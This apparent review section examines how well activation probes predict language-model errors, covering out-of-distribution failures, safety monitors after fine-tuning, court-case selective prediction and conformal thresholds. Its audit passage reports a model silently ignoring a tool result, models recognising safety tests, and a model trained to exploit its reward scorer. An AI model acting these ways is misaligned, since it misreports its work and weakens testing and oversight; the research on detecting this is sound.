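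### Shortcuts in the training data

A probe can also fail on new data because it learned a shortcut that only worked on the old data. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports such a shortcut in RAGTruth, the set of document-based answers on which Hussain and Kantarcioglu's 22 methods did poorly. RAGTruth mixes three tasks, and knowing the task helps predict whether an answer contains invented content. Llama 2 7B invented content in 86% of its answers when it turned structured data into text, 52% when it answered questions and 46% when it wrote summaries.

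On the full mixture of tasks, a rule that flags all data-to-text answers and no others has an AUROC of 0.71. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier scored 0.70, and ReDeEP, a more elaborate detector that uses the model's attention, scored 0.73. A logistic regression probe reached 0.80 on the mixture but only 0.64 to 0.69 within each task. When Dubanowska and colleagues applied the probe to SQuAD, a reading comprehension set, its AUROC fell to 0.51. A bank that tests a predictor on loan applications and customer letters together could likewise overestimate how well it works if the bank's model makes more mistakes on one of them.

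Few studies seem to test directly whether a predictor developed on exam questions works on real clinical, legal or financial records, which is the change that matters most here. Wang's probes became less reliable even when moved between two benchmarks of real company filings. *Grounding Probes* (2026) describes probes that detect unsupported answers from the activations of a second model that reads the answers. It makes no claim about medicine, law or finance, and reports that the probes' default threshold became less suitable on new datasets.

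### New wording and new languages

Changes in wording seem to harm thresholds more than rankings. *HACK* reports results for probes for errors that a model makes despite having the right knowledge. Their performance differed by less than 5% between their own prompt settings and new ones. Villuri and colleagues, by contrast, had to reset the threshold on a model's output scores when they rephrased the prompt.

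Adding "not" to statements can also reverse how a probe ranks true and false ones. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes from layer 4 onwards that were trained on plain factual statements were nearly perfect on similar statements. When "not" was added, probes from layers 4 to 10 had AUROCs near zero, which means they almost always gave false statements higher truth scores than true ones. Probes from the middle layers handled both versions well. A test on plain statements alone would not have shown that the middle layers were a better choice.

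In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) studied how changing the language affects hallucination detectors. They asked four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters about capitals, countries and official languages in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. They also asked multiple-choice questions in science and the humanities in every language but Urdu. Their detectors were small neural networks that used either activations or attention scores from the last layer at the first answer token.

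The models did much worse outside English. Average accuracy on questions about capitals fell from 77% in English to about 26% in Urdu. The AUROC of a detector trained and tested in the same language fell less, from 0.79 in English to about 0.70 in Urdu.

Datta and colleagues conclude that detectors are fairly robust within a language, but their comparison slightly understates how much the detectors lose. They compare percentage falls in accuracy and AUROC, although a useless detector still has an AUROC of 0.5. The fall in AUROC from 0.79 to 0.70 removes almost a third of the detector's advantage over guessing. On humanities questions in Bengali, the AUROC was about 0.62, a loss of more than half of that advantage.

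The detector did much worse when it was trained only on English data. The AUROCs below are for the detector based on attention scores, averaged over the four models on questions about capitals. The figures for English-only training are calculated from the reported percentage falls.

| Test language | Trained on that language | Trained on English only | Trained on all five languages |
|---|---|---|---|
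| German | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Hindi | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Bengali | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Urdu | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.67 |

A hospital that validated its detector in English would get almost no warning of errors in Urdu, the language in which the model made the most mistakes. One detector can cover several languages, but it needs labelled answers in each.

### After an update to the model

Most tests of model updates use safety monitors, which are probes that detect things like harmful requests, rather than correctness probes. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained four kinds of monitor on two models, then updated the models without changing the monitors. The updates were either quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory, or fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small sets of added weights, or QLoRA, which does the same on a quantised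 model. Duan measured 2,520 combinations of model, monitor, update, layer and training sample.

| Update | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 1.9% of combinations | None |
| LoRA | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The damage depended heavily on what the monitor detected. Monitors for private information had large drops in 57% of combinations, compared with only 8% for monitors that separated unsafe requests from harmless ones with similar wording. Probes retrained on the new activations regained most of the lost performance, so fine-tuning had mostly moved the signal rather than erased it. Duan also repaired the old probes without labels by realigning the new activations. In a smaller follow-up test, this worked in all 111 cases that needed repair.

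Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, got a more encouraging result after heavier updates. He trained probes to detect harmful requests in four base models, which have had no training as assistants, then applied the probes unchanged to the chat versions and to versions trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. AUROC on the original set of prompts changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, even though the direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees.

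The two studies may not disagree. Tsatsos trained his probes on XSTest, a set that pairs harmless requests such as "How can I kill a Python process?" with dangerous ones, and Duan's most stable monitors used the same set. *NeuroFilter* (2026) likewise reports that most layers' probes for private information became less accurate when moved from Qwen 2.5 7B to its chat version, and recommends retraining them.

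Thresholds were again less stable than rankings. On a separate set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, Tsatsos's probes raised false alarms on 29% to 42% of them with the base models and 38% to 68% with the reasoning versions at the same threshold. AUROC on that set changed by no more than 0.042.

Updating a model can also change which questions it answers correctly, and therefore the labels a correctness probe has to predict, whereas a harmful request is still harmful after the update. For example, if fine-tuning teaches a model about a drug interaction, the label for its answer changes from "wrong" to "right". A probe could detect the same property as before and still make worse predictions.

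Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, did test correctness, and moved probes between entirely different models. They describe each activation by its angles to the activations of a fixed set of example questions, called anchors:

angle = arccos(u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖))

Here u is the new activation and v is an anchor's activation. If one model's activations were a rotated copy of another's, an ordinary probe trained on the first model would have weights pointing in the wrong direction for the second, but the angle between u and v would be the same in both. The method needs no labelled answers from the new model, which only has to process the anchors.

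Probes were trained to predict whether a model's solution to a competition mathematics problem would be right, after the model had written 128 tokens. Probes transferred between four models had an average AUROC of 0.780, compared with 0.779 for ordinary probes trained on the target model's own labelled solutions. But on a fifth model, GPT-OSS-20B, the transferred probe scored only 0.524. A probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself scored about 0.785, so that model's activations did contain the signal. A user could not have predicted this failure from the results on the other four models, and could have discovered it only by grading some of GPT-OSS-20B's answers.

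### One correctness signal or several

Two explanations could account for a probe working on some new subjects and failing on others. The model may have one general signal of correctness, which each probe learns along with quirks of its training data. Or it may have separate signals for different kinds of task, so that a probe trained on one kind is of little use on another.

The trivia direction worked on cities, birth years and simple arithmetic, and Tan and colleagues' probes worked on repeated errors in a subject outside their training. Both results favour a shared signal. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested probes in Llama 3.3 70B on true and false statements and on several kinds of lying. Probes trained on one kind of lie, in which the model's instructions reversed what counted as honest, had an AUROC of only about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements. But one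 probe trained on all the datasets did well on each of them.

The strongest evidence that different tasks have separate correctness signals comes from Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They trained correctness probes on seven sets of questions covering general knowledge, reading, biology and mathematics. Probes trained on one general knowledge set worked on the others, but transfer to and from biology and mathematics was poor. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and pairs with higher similarity tended to transfer better.

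The cosines are weaker evidence than they look. Two random directions in a 3,584-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a value of 0.3 would be a substantial overlap, although Azizian and colleagues call these directions nearly orthogonal. Tsatsos also found that the angle between two models' directions was a poor predictor of whether a probe still worked.

Two of their other experiments are more informative. In one, they trained a probe on six sets and tested it on the seventh, and performance fell substantially whichever set they held out. In the other, they used labelled answers from the seventh set to find the best weighted combination of the other six probes. If all six contained the same general signal, a combination should have been able to isolate it, but the best combination did worse than a probe trained on the seventh set. This suggests that any shared signal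 is only part of what makes probes accurate. There could still be a shared signal, because the probe trained on the seventh set could also use cues specific to that set.

These experiments also help to interpret the probe that did well after training on everything. Suppose w₁ detects errors in trivia and w₂ detects errors in mathematics. The score from their sum is:

(w₁ + w₂)·h = w₁·h + w₂·h

If w₂·h is almost the same for every trivia question, the sum ranks trivia answers just as w₁ does. One direction can therefore work on both subjects even if the model has a separate, unrelated signal for each. Azizian and colleagues found that adding up separately trained probes worked about as well as training one probe on all the sets. Good results after training on every subject could therefore come from one shared signal or from separate ones, and only a test on a subject left out of training can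 distinguish the two.

The evidence suggests a fairly broad signal for recalling facts, which may reflect confidence or familiarity, and more specialised signals for calculation and for answers based on documents. Questions that led to "I don't know" scored low, which fits this pattern, as does the poor transfer that Orgad and colleagues found between different kinds of dataset. The models that Yax and colleagues trained to predict their own accuracy also relied on output consistency instead when the subject was unfamiliar. Medicine may need its own probe even for factual questions, since Azizian and colleagues' biology set differed from general knowledge.

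### Tests on the deployer's own data

Published results can help an organisation choose a method, but they can't replace a test on its own records. The failures above suggest what that test should include:

1. Have experts grade the model's answers to a random sample of real questions. The number of errors in the sample matters most. With 50 wrong answers and 200 right ones, an AUROC of 0.80 has a margin of error of about 0.08 either way. If the model is right 90% of the time, finding 50 errors takes about 500 graded answers.
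2. Calculate AUROC separately for each task, document type and language. Compare the pooled figure with a rule that uses only the type of task, as Dubanowska and colleagues did.
3. Compare the probe with a text classifier on a type of question that neither had in training. On familiar questions, the text classifier may look better than it really is.
4. Leave one department or document type out of training altogether. The result gives some idea of what will happen when users bring a new kind of question.
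5. Set the threshold on one part of the local sample, then count missed errors and false alarms on another part.
6. Repeat the test with the prompt wordings that staff actually use.
7. After fine-tuning or a change of model, run the same questions again and grade the new answers. The old correctness labels belong to the old model. Quantisation did little harm in Duan's tests, so a smaller sample may be enough after that.

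A court office that handles ten kinds of case may not have 50 errors of each kind to test on. It could combine similar kinds, or send every answer about the rarer kinds to a reviewer until it has enough graded answers.

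## Turning a score into a decision, tested on court cases

After testing a predictor on its own records, an organisation knows how well the risk scores rank answers, but it must still decide which answers to release and which to send to a reviewer. That decision depends on how common errors are and how serious each kind of mistake is, and AUROC reflects neither. In a test on 1,517 Indian court cases, a system that withheld more than half of a model's answers raised accuracy from 55% to 85% on those it released. However, its predictor may have worked by judging the cases itself.

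### The cost of a review and the cost of a missed error

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) defines a selective prediction system's selective risk as the average loss on the answers it releases. When each answer is either right or wrong, this is the error rate among the released answers. If the risk score ranks answers well, releasing fewer lowers the selective risk. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) credits Chow with formalising this trade-off between coverage and selective risk.

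The best threshold follows from the costs. Let p be the probability that an answer is wrong, r the cost of reviewing it, and m the cost of releasing it if it is wrong. Releasing the answer has an expected cost of p × m. Reviewing it costs r, assuming that the reviewer corrects every error. Reviewing is therefore cheaper when:

p > r/m

If a lawyer's review costs £15 and a wrong answer costs £300 to put right, the threshold for review is a 0.05 probability of error. A missed error costs 20 times as much as an unnecessary review, so even an answer that is 94% likely to be right is worth reviewing. If reviewers catch only 80% of the errors they see, the threshold rises to 0.0625 because each review prevents less loss on average.

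This rule needs calibrated probabilities. If a probe puts the risk of an answer at 2% when it is really 10%, the lawyer will never see that answer.

Many organisations can't assign a cost to a missed error, but they know how many answers they can review. *Node Classification With Integrated Reject Option* (Bhaskar, Gayen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes cost-based methods, in which the costs determine the coverage (the share of answers released), from coverage-based methods, which fix the coverage in advance. A court office with time to check 200 of 1,000 answers would set its coverage at 80% and review the 200 with the highest scores.

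### An AUROC of 0.75 on 10,000 answers

Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, 5% of them wrong, and a probe ranks them with an AUROC of 0.75. This is about what Wang's probes achieved on confident errors in company filings. To work out the reviewer's workload, suppose also that the scores of right answers follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores of wrong answers follow the same curve, shifted upwards by d. Then:

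AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. An AUROC of 0.75 gives d = 0.954, so the two curves overlap heavily.

A threshold of 1.282 flags 10% of the right answers. It is 0.328 above the average score of a wrong answer, and 37% of wrong answers score higher. The reviewer therefore sees 950 right answers and 186 wrong ones, so about one in six flagged answers is wrong. The other 314 wrong answers are among the 8,864 unflagged ones, where the error rate is 3.5%, only 1.5 percentage points lower than the 5% rate for all answers.

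The table compares this threshold with others. The last column totals the reviews and missed errors, counting each missed error as 20 reviews.

| Review an answer if its risk is above | Answers reviewed | Errors caught | Flags that are real errors | Error rate among unflagged answers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | 0 | 0 | – | 5% | 10,000 |
| 10.2% | 1,136 | 186 (37%) | 16% | 3.5% | 7,420 |
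| 5% | 3,350 | 342 (68%) | 10% | 2.4% | 6,520 |
| 2.4% | 6,420 | 450 (90%) | 7% | 1.4% | 7,420 |
| Review everything | 10,000 | 500 | 5% | – | 10,000 |

At these costs, the threshold with the lowest total cost is r/m = 1/20, or 5%, which matches the rule. Using the probe costs about a third less than reviewing everything. That is a real benefit from a mediocre predictor, but reviewers still have to read a third of the answers, and almost a third of the errors are missed.

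Catching 90% of the errors means reviewing 64% of all answers. This is the best choice only when missing an error is about 42 times as bad as doing a review, which is plausible for a dangerous drug interaction. To catch 90% of errors while flagging only 10% of right answers, a probe would need an AUROC of about 0.965, and two-thirds of its flags would still be false alarms.

### Withholding or reversing predictions about court cases

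Santra, Datta and Ghosh (2026), in *Peeking Inside LLMs*, tested what happens when a system acts on a correctness predictor's predictions. They gave court cases to Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. For cases from the Supreme Court of India, the models had to answer "Accept" or "Reject". For cases from the European Court of Human Rights, they had to say whether the facts showed a violation of human rights. The models gave one-word answers without written reasoning.

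The predictor was a neural network with one hidden layer of 256 units. It read activations at the first token of the answer, from either the attention blocks or the feed-forward blocks. Santra and colleagues tried the middle layer, the last layer, and averages over three neighbouring layers. They trained each predictor on 60% of the training cases, used 20% to decide when to stop training, and measured AUROC on the remaining 20%. The best predictors scored 0.93 to 0.95 on the Indian cases and 0.89 to 0.92 on the European ones.

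They then ran the models and predictors on separate test sets of 1,517 Indian and 2,998 European cases. When the predictor classified an answer as wrong, the system either withheld it and returned "not sure", or reversed it, so that "Accept" became "Reject". The results below are for predictors that used activations from the last three layers, with feed-forward activations for India and attention activations for Europe.

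| Court and model | Accuracy, model alone | Accuracy after withholding (share answered) | Accuracy after reversing | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, Llama | 54.8% | 84.5% (43%) | 74.9% | 85% | 34% |
| India, Mistral | 58.8% | 77.3% (54%) | 70.3% | 71% | 30% |
| India, Qwen | 59.2% | 74.2% (72%) | 75.7% | 54% | 10% |
| Europe, Llama | 55.2% | 74.3% (62%) | 75.1% | 63% | 16% |
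| Europe, Mistral | 61.3% | 81.5% (49%) | 69.4% | 77% | 35% |
| Europe, Qwen | 54.1% | 75.3% (61%) | 73.1% | 65% | 21% |

All of these systems were more accurate than the models alone. The best-known figure is 84.5%, for Llama on the Indian cases, but the system withheld a third of Llama's correct answers to reach it. Llama alone got about 832 cases right and 685 wrong. The predictor flagged about 584 of the wrong answers and 284 of the right ones. Of the answers the system released, 15.5% were still wrong.

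The choice of layer mattered a lot for Qwen. On the Indian cases, a predictor that used feed-forward activations from Qwen's middle layers caught only 6% of the errors. The reported European results for Llama may contain a mistake, because two predictors have identical figures in every column.

The models were poor at both tasks. Half of the Indian test cases ended in acceptance, so Llama's 54.8% accuracy is barely better than chance. In Europe, 66% of the test cases were violations, so always answering "violation" would have beaten all three models. When a model is often wrong, more of the answers a predictor flags will be errors. About two-thirds of the answers flagged for Llama on the Indian cases were wrong. If Llama had been wrong only 5% of the time, and the predictor had caught the same share of errors and falsely flagged the same share of correct answers, only 12% of the flagged answers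 would have been wrong.

Santra and colleagues' predictor flags an answer when it estimates the probability of an error to be above 0.5. This rule is sensible for reversing answers, but using it to withhold them amounts to setting r/m at 0.5, which suits a court only if a missed error is just twice as bad as a review. Most courts would want a lower threshold, and would therefore have to withhold even more answers.

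### What the Indian cases are about

Santra and colleagues describe the Indian task as predicting bail decisions, but the dataset covers appeals in general. Exploration Lab's *Court Judgment Prediction with Explanation (CJPE)*, a page by the dataset's creators, defines the task as predicting whether the court accepted or denied an appeal. The two cases that Bhaskar and colleagues examine in detail are an appeal against a conviction for stealing a gold chain and a labour dispute over an employee's report on damaged goods, neither of which is about bail. The prompt that Santra and colleagues gave their models also refers to an "appeal" and never mentions bail. These results therefore don't test how well the models would help a court with bail applications.

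The documents also differ from what a court reads before it decides a case. They are the Supreme Court's own judgments, from 1947 to 2020, without the closing passages that state the decision but with much of the reasoning left in. In the labour case, the classifier's input includes the judges' remark that "this evidence is patently unreliable". Predicting the outcome from such a text is much easier than predicting it from the papers in a pending case.

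### The predictor as a second judge of the case

A correctness predictor for a yes/no task may not need to detect anything about the model's errors. The argument runs as follows:

1. The task has two possible outcomes, and the model's answer is known.
2. If the answer is right, the true outcome is the one the model gave. If it is wrong, the true outcome is the other one.
3. Anyone who knows the model's answer and the true outcome therefore knows whether the answer is right, and anyone who knows the answer and whether it is right knows the outcome.
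4. Activations at the answer token carry information about both the model's answer and the text of the case.
5. A predictor can therefore succeed by learning to judge the cases and flagging every answer that disagrees with its own verdict.

The two-digit comparison that Sun and colleagues used on arithmetic works in the same way, except that knowing the model's digit is wrong still leaves nine candidates. When there are only two possible outcomes, predicting whether the model is correct is the same task as predicting the outcome.

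Reversing the flagged answers outputs this second verdict. Comparing a model alone with the same model plus a predictor is therefore unequal, because the language model received no labelled cases, while the predictor for the Indian court learned from about 3,000. A fairer comparison is with ordinary classifiers that other researchers trained on the same court data.

For the European cases, *Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English* (Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras, 2019) tested a simple classifier that counts words and short phrases, and a version of BERT adapted to long documents. The paper reports precision and recall averaged over the two outcomes, which imply accuracies of about 74% and 86% respectively. For the Indian cases, the dataset's creators trained a neural text classifier on the same training set. Bhaskar and colleagues later built a classifier that also used citations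 between cases.

| System | Learned from labelled cases | Accuracy, India | Accuracy, Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best language model alone | No | 59.2% | 61.3% |
| Best result after reversing | Yes | 75.7% | 75.1% |
| Word-counting classifier | Yes | About 50% | About 74% |
| Neural text classifier | Yes | 75.1% | About 86% |
| Classifier with citations | Yes | 79.9%, with 1% of cases withheld | – |

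On the European cases, counting words and phrases did about as well as the best system that used a language model's activations. On the Indian cases, word counts were useless, but a neural text classifier did as well as the reversed answers. Bhaskar and colleagues' classifier was also better at selective prediction. It answered 67% of the Indian cases with 87.2% accuracy, while Llama with its predictor answered 43% with 84.5% accuracy. Part of the classifier's advantage came from using nearly 25,000 additional unlabelled cases.

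These comparisons show that a second classifier could account for the results, but they don't prove that the predictors worked that way. The share of flagged answers that were wrong is better evidence. If a predictor detected only that a model was guessing between two options, about half of the flagged answers would be wrong, and reversing them wouldn't improve accuracy. About 67% of the answers flagged for Llama on the Indian cases were wrong, and about 80% of those flagged for Qwen, so the predictors must have used some information about which outcome was correct.

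That information could still have come from the language model's own assessment of the case. Villuri and colleagues' small model ranked true conclusions above false ones but answered YES to every conclusion because its threshold was wrong. Llama might also have ranked the appeals reasonably well, and a fitted threshold on its margin might have recovered much of the gain. Santra and colleagues did not test the margin. They also did not train a text classifier on the same labelled cases and flag the answers that disagreed with it. If that classifier had caught as many errors, the activations would have added no information specific to the language model's mistakes.

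Even if a court office only wants a predictor that catches errors, how the predictor works affects what the office should buy. If a classifier trained on past cases is 75% accurate and the language model is 55% accurate, the office could use the classifier instead. But the classifier would need new labelled cases for each new kind of question, whereas a general signal of error might carry over.

### A change in the balance of outcomes

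The predictors seem to have done worse on the test sets than on the cases held out of the training sets, where their high AUROCs were measured. For Llama on the Indian cases, the predictor in the table had an AUROC of 0.95 on the held-out training cases. On the test set, it flagged 85% of wrong answers and 34% of right ones, which implies an AUROC of about 0.85 under the bell-curve assumption from the workload example.

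One likely cause is a change in the balance of outcomes. The court rejected 62% of appeals in the Indian training set but 50% in the test set. This change would affect a predictor's AUROC even if the model answered at random. In the training set, the model's "Reject" answers would be right 62% of the time and its "Accept" answers 38%, so a predictor that flagged every "Accept" as a likely error would have an AUROC of 0.62. In the test set, both answers would be right equally often, and the same predictor would have an AUROC of 0.50.

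The European data changed in the opposite direction, from 50% violations in the training cases to 66% in the test cases. Chalkidis and colleagues, who created the dataset, balanced the training set so that models would not favour one outcome. A court office that does the same should set its threshold on cases in their natural proportions. The test cases were also newer, dating from 2014 to 2018, while the training cases dated from 1959 to 2013. For the European predictors in the table, the test results imply AUROCs of about 0.78 to 0.82.

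### Conformal calibration

An organisation should choose its threshold based on costs, but doing so doesn't guarantee a limit on how many errors get through. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that ranking errors well doesn't guarantee the error rate among the selected answers either. Conformal calibration uses graded examples to set a threshold with a mathematical guarantee, though the guarantee is often weaker than users expect.

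In its standard form, it starts with n graded cases that the predictor did not train on. Each case gets a score of 1 minus the probability that the predictor gave to the true outcome, so a high score means the predictor did badly. For a permitted miss rate α, the threshold is:

q = the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. With 99 graded cases and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest score. For a new case, the system lists every outcome whose score would be q or less. If the new case comes from the same source as the graded ones, its true outcome's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. That score therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the list includes the true outcome.

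For a yes/no question, the list may contain one outcome, both or neither. A natural rule is to release the answer when the list contains exactly one outcome and send the case to a reviewer otherwise. Bhaskar and colleagues used a similar rule as a baseline, withholding an answer when the list contained more than one outcome.

The 90% guarantee covers all cases together, including those sent to a reviewer. Suppose the list contains both outcomes in 600 of 1,000 cases and one outcome in the other 400. A list of both outcomes can't miss the true one, so all 100 permitted misses can fall among the 400 released answers. A quarter of the released answers would then be wrong, even though the guarantee held exactly. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) notes that the guarantee also doesn't apply to each subject separately. A hospital's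 system could meet its overall target while failing badly on questions about children's doses.

Another method, conformal risk control, can limit the share of all cases in which the system releases a wrong answer. This share is easy to mistake for the error rate among released answers, which is higher when the system withholds some answers. On 1,517 Indian cases, Llama with its predictor released about 101 wrong answers, which is 6.7% of all cases but 15.5% of released answers. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) argues that the error rate among released answers is more useful, because users know whether the system has answered.

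Some newer methods directly target the error rate among released answers. The rule in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) calculates an upper confidence bound on that rate at each threshold, then picks the most permissive threshold whose bound meets the target. Suppose a threshold releases 200 graded answers and 4 are wrong. The observed error rate is 2%, but a standard 95% upper bound is about 4.5%, so the threshold would fail a 3% target. An organisation therefore needs many graded answers to support a strict target.

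Ashok and May set a looser 90% threshold for their probes. They relied on the observed rate in the validation examples without allowing for chance, so the standard conformal guarantee doesn't cover their threshold. Agreement fell below 90% in some of their tests.

An auditor may care more about the share of errors caught. The same ranking argument works if the graded examples are all wrong answers. With 99 known errors, flagging every answer that scores at least as high as the 10th lowest of them gives at least a 90% chance of catching a new error. This guarantee doesn't limit how many answers the auditor must review. With the probe in the earlier example, it would be about 64% of all answers.

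All these guarantees depend on new cases resembling the graded ones. The usual assumption is exchangeability, which means that reordering the old and new cases would not change their joint probability. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) calls this the minimal condition for conformal guarantees, and it is slightly weaker than independence. Both court datasets break this assumption. A threshold calibrated on Indian cases with 62% rejections has no guarantee on cases with 50% rejections, nor does one calibrated on European cases from before 2014 when it is used on later ones. A change of subject, prompt or model can also break the assumption, and the calculation does not detect this.

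### When reviewers trust unflagged answers

If a system flags some answers, a clerk may assume that somebody has checked the others. This would be an example of automation bias, psychologists' term for relying too readily on an automated aid. Neither Santra and colleagues nor Bhaskar and colleagues tested their systems with human reviewers, so their results can't show how often this would happen.

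A moderate predictor can easily lose its benefit if clerks stop reading the answers it doesn't flag. Suppose that before a court office installs the probe with an AUROC of 0.75, its clerks skim all 10,000 answers and notice 30% of the 500 errors, or 150. Afterwards they read only the 1,136 flagged answers, which contain 186 errors. If they catch 80% of those, they find 149, so the office saves a lot of reading but catches no more errors than before.

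Human reviewers also make errors, but in law they can be much more accurate than these models. Five legal experts predicted the outcomes of 56 test cases from the Indian dataset, and agreed with the court in 89% to 98% of them, or 94% on average. If such experts decided the cases that Llama's predictor withheld, and found them no harder than the rest, the combined accuracy would be about 90%. The experts would have 43% less to read, but the combined accuracy would be lower than if they had read every case. The additional errors would all be among the unflagged answers, which a reader who trusted the system would not check.

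## Running a predictor in a deployed system

An organisation can use a model's activations to score every answer as the model gives it, so that risky answers reach a reviewer before anyone acts on them. The organisation or the model's developer can also use activations to audit the model before release. Scoring has to use little compute because it may happen thousands of times a day, and a probe detects only what someone trained it to detect. A release audit happens once per version, so auditors can use far more compute on each activation and look for problems that nobody anticipated.

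### Examining a model before release

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool that Anthropic used to audit its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release. A natural language autoencoder turns an activation into a short written description. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study, which work as follows:

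1. The verbaliser receives one activation, h, and writes a description of it, up to about 500 tokens long.
2. The reconstructor reads only the description and computes an activation, ĥ, from it.
3. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that bring ĥ close to h, and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the remaining gap.

The measure of success is the share of the variation in activations that survives this round trip:

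share explained = 1 − average(‖h − ĥ‖²) / average(‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The autoencoders in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8. Nobody has to label activations, so an auditor doesn't need to decide in advance what to look for.

Because nothing in this training requires the descriptions to be true, the researchers checked their main findings by other means.

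| What the descriptions indicated | How the researchers checked it |
|---|---|
| An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language because it represented the user as a native speaker of that language | They found training examples with prompts translated into English and replies left in the original language |
| The model ignored a tool's result and reported a figure it had computed earlier | They traced which features in the activations contributed to the reply |
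| The model represented some safety tests as tests without mentioning this | They changed the prompts and activations in ways that should raise or lower the measure |

The second case would matter to a bank whose model uses a calculator or a database. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum with the answer 491 and rigged its tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict, although it had instructions to report results accurately. The tracing method showed that both numbers influenced the reply, but the one computed earlier influenced it more.

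The third case is a model detecting that it is being tested. If it then behaves differently, good test results may not carry over to real use. Anthropic researchers took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as "aware" if the description of any token referred to a test. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, gives rates of 26% on a coding benchmark, 16% on a test of destructive actions and less than 1% in real conversations. Steering the model towards or away from representing a test raised or lowered the measure as expected. Making the prompts more realistic lowered it or left it unchanged, though some of the differences were within noise.

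These percentages are better for comparing tests than for estimating how often the model detects a test. If the grader wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 descriptions, and these mistakes were independent, about 5% of responses would wrongly count as aware.

In a further test, automated auditors investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scores its replies. Its odd habits included putting chocolate in recipes. With the autoencoder but no access to the training data, the auditors identified the underlying motive 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% with other tools. The autoencoder's descriptions did not significantly increase the number of odd habits the auditors found.

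### How far to trust the descriptions

The descriptions sometimes include made-up details. One description for a prompt about a rabbit and a carrot quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about details, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more reliable. An auditor can check claims about the text by reading it, but can't check claims about the model's reasoning this way, so those are harder to verify.

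Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstructing an activation well from its description shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the activation. A library shelf mark similarly identifies a book without describing its contents. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites results from a related tool built by Chalnev. The tool's descriptions identified the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

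*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) raises the possibility that a verbaliser and a reconstructor trained together develop a private code, and tests for it by substituting an independently trained reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw little sign of such a code, since reconstruction became only slightly worse when they paraphrased the descriptions, reordered them or translated them into French. But better reconstruction doesn't always make a better audit tool. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Bazzani and Mossing tested whether descriptions could reveal, for example, that a model had silently fabricated something. Results on all their tests improved early in training, but extended training made some results worse.

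These tools are therefore most useful for suggesting hypotheses that an auditor then checks. They also require far too much computation to score every answer. At about 500 tokens per description, describing every token of a 500-token answer would require generating about 250,000 tokens. A probe can score the same answer with a few thousand multiplications, but organisations face several practical obstacles to using one.

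### Getting access to the activations

Most users of commercial models have no access to activations. Even an organisation that runs an open model on its own machines may not have access, because its software may not return activations. Jung and Chang (2026), in *Metamorphic Evidence as a Runtime Reliability Signal for Small Language Models*, studied this situation using five models of 1.5 to 11 billion parameters and software that returned only tokens and token probabilities.

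Jung and Chang used the model's responses to edited versions of each question in place of its activations. One edit leaves the right answer unchanged, and the other should normally change it. For example, one problem might be "Ana has 12 pens, 3 more than Ben. How many does Ben have?" The first edit adds a sentence saying that all quantities are exactly as given, so the answer should still be 9. The second replaces "more" with "fewer", so the answer should become 15. A logistic regression combines the responses to these edits with features such as the original answer's length and token probability. Jung and Chang fitted it on graded answers from the other four models, so it needed none from the model it scored.

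On 4,497 answers to mathematics problems, this score had an AUROC of 0.863, compared with 0.734 for the average log token probability. Nearly all of the benefit came from the edit that should not affect the answer, which changed 71.8% of wrong answers but only 8.9% of right ones. When the edit should have changed the answer, the model kept its original answer about equally often whether that answer was wrong (11.4%) or right (10.3%). More than a quarter of the wrong answers stayed the same after the edit that should not affect them, so confident errors remain a problem for this method too.

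Jung and Chang then used the score to decide what to do with each answer. The system returned high-scoring answers directly to the user. For the rest, it sampled two more answers, returned the majority answer if at least two of the three agreed, and otherwise declined to answer.

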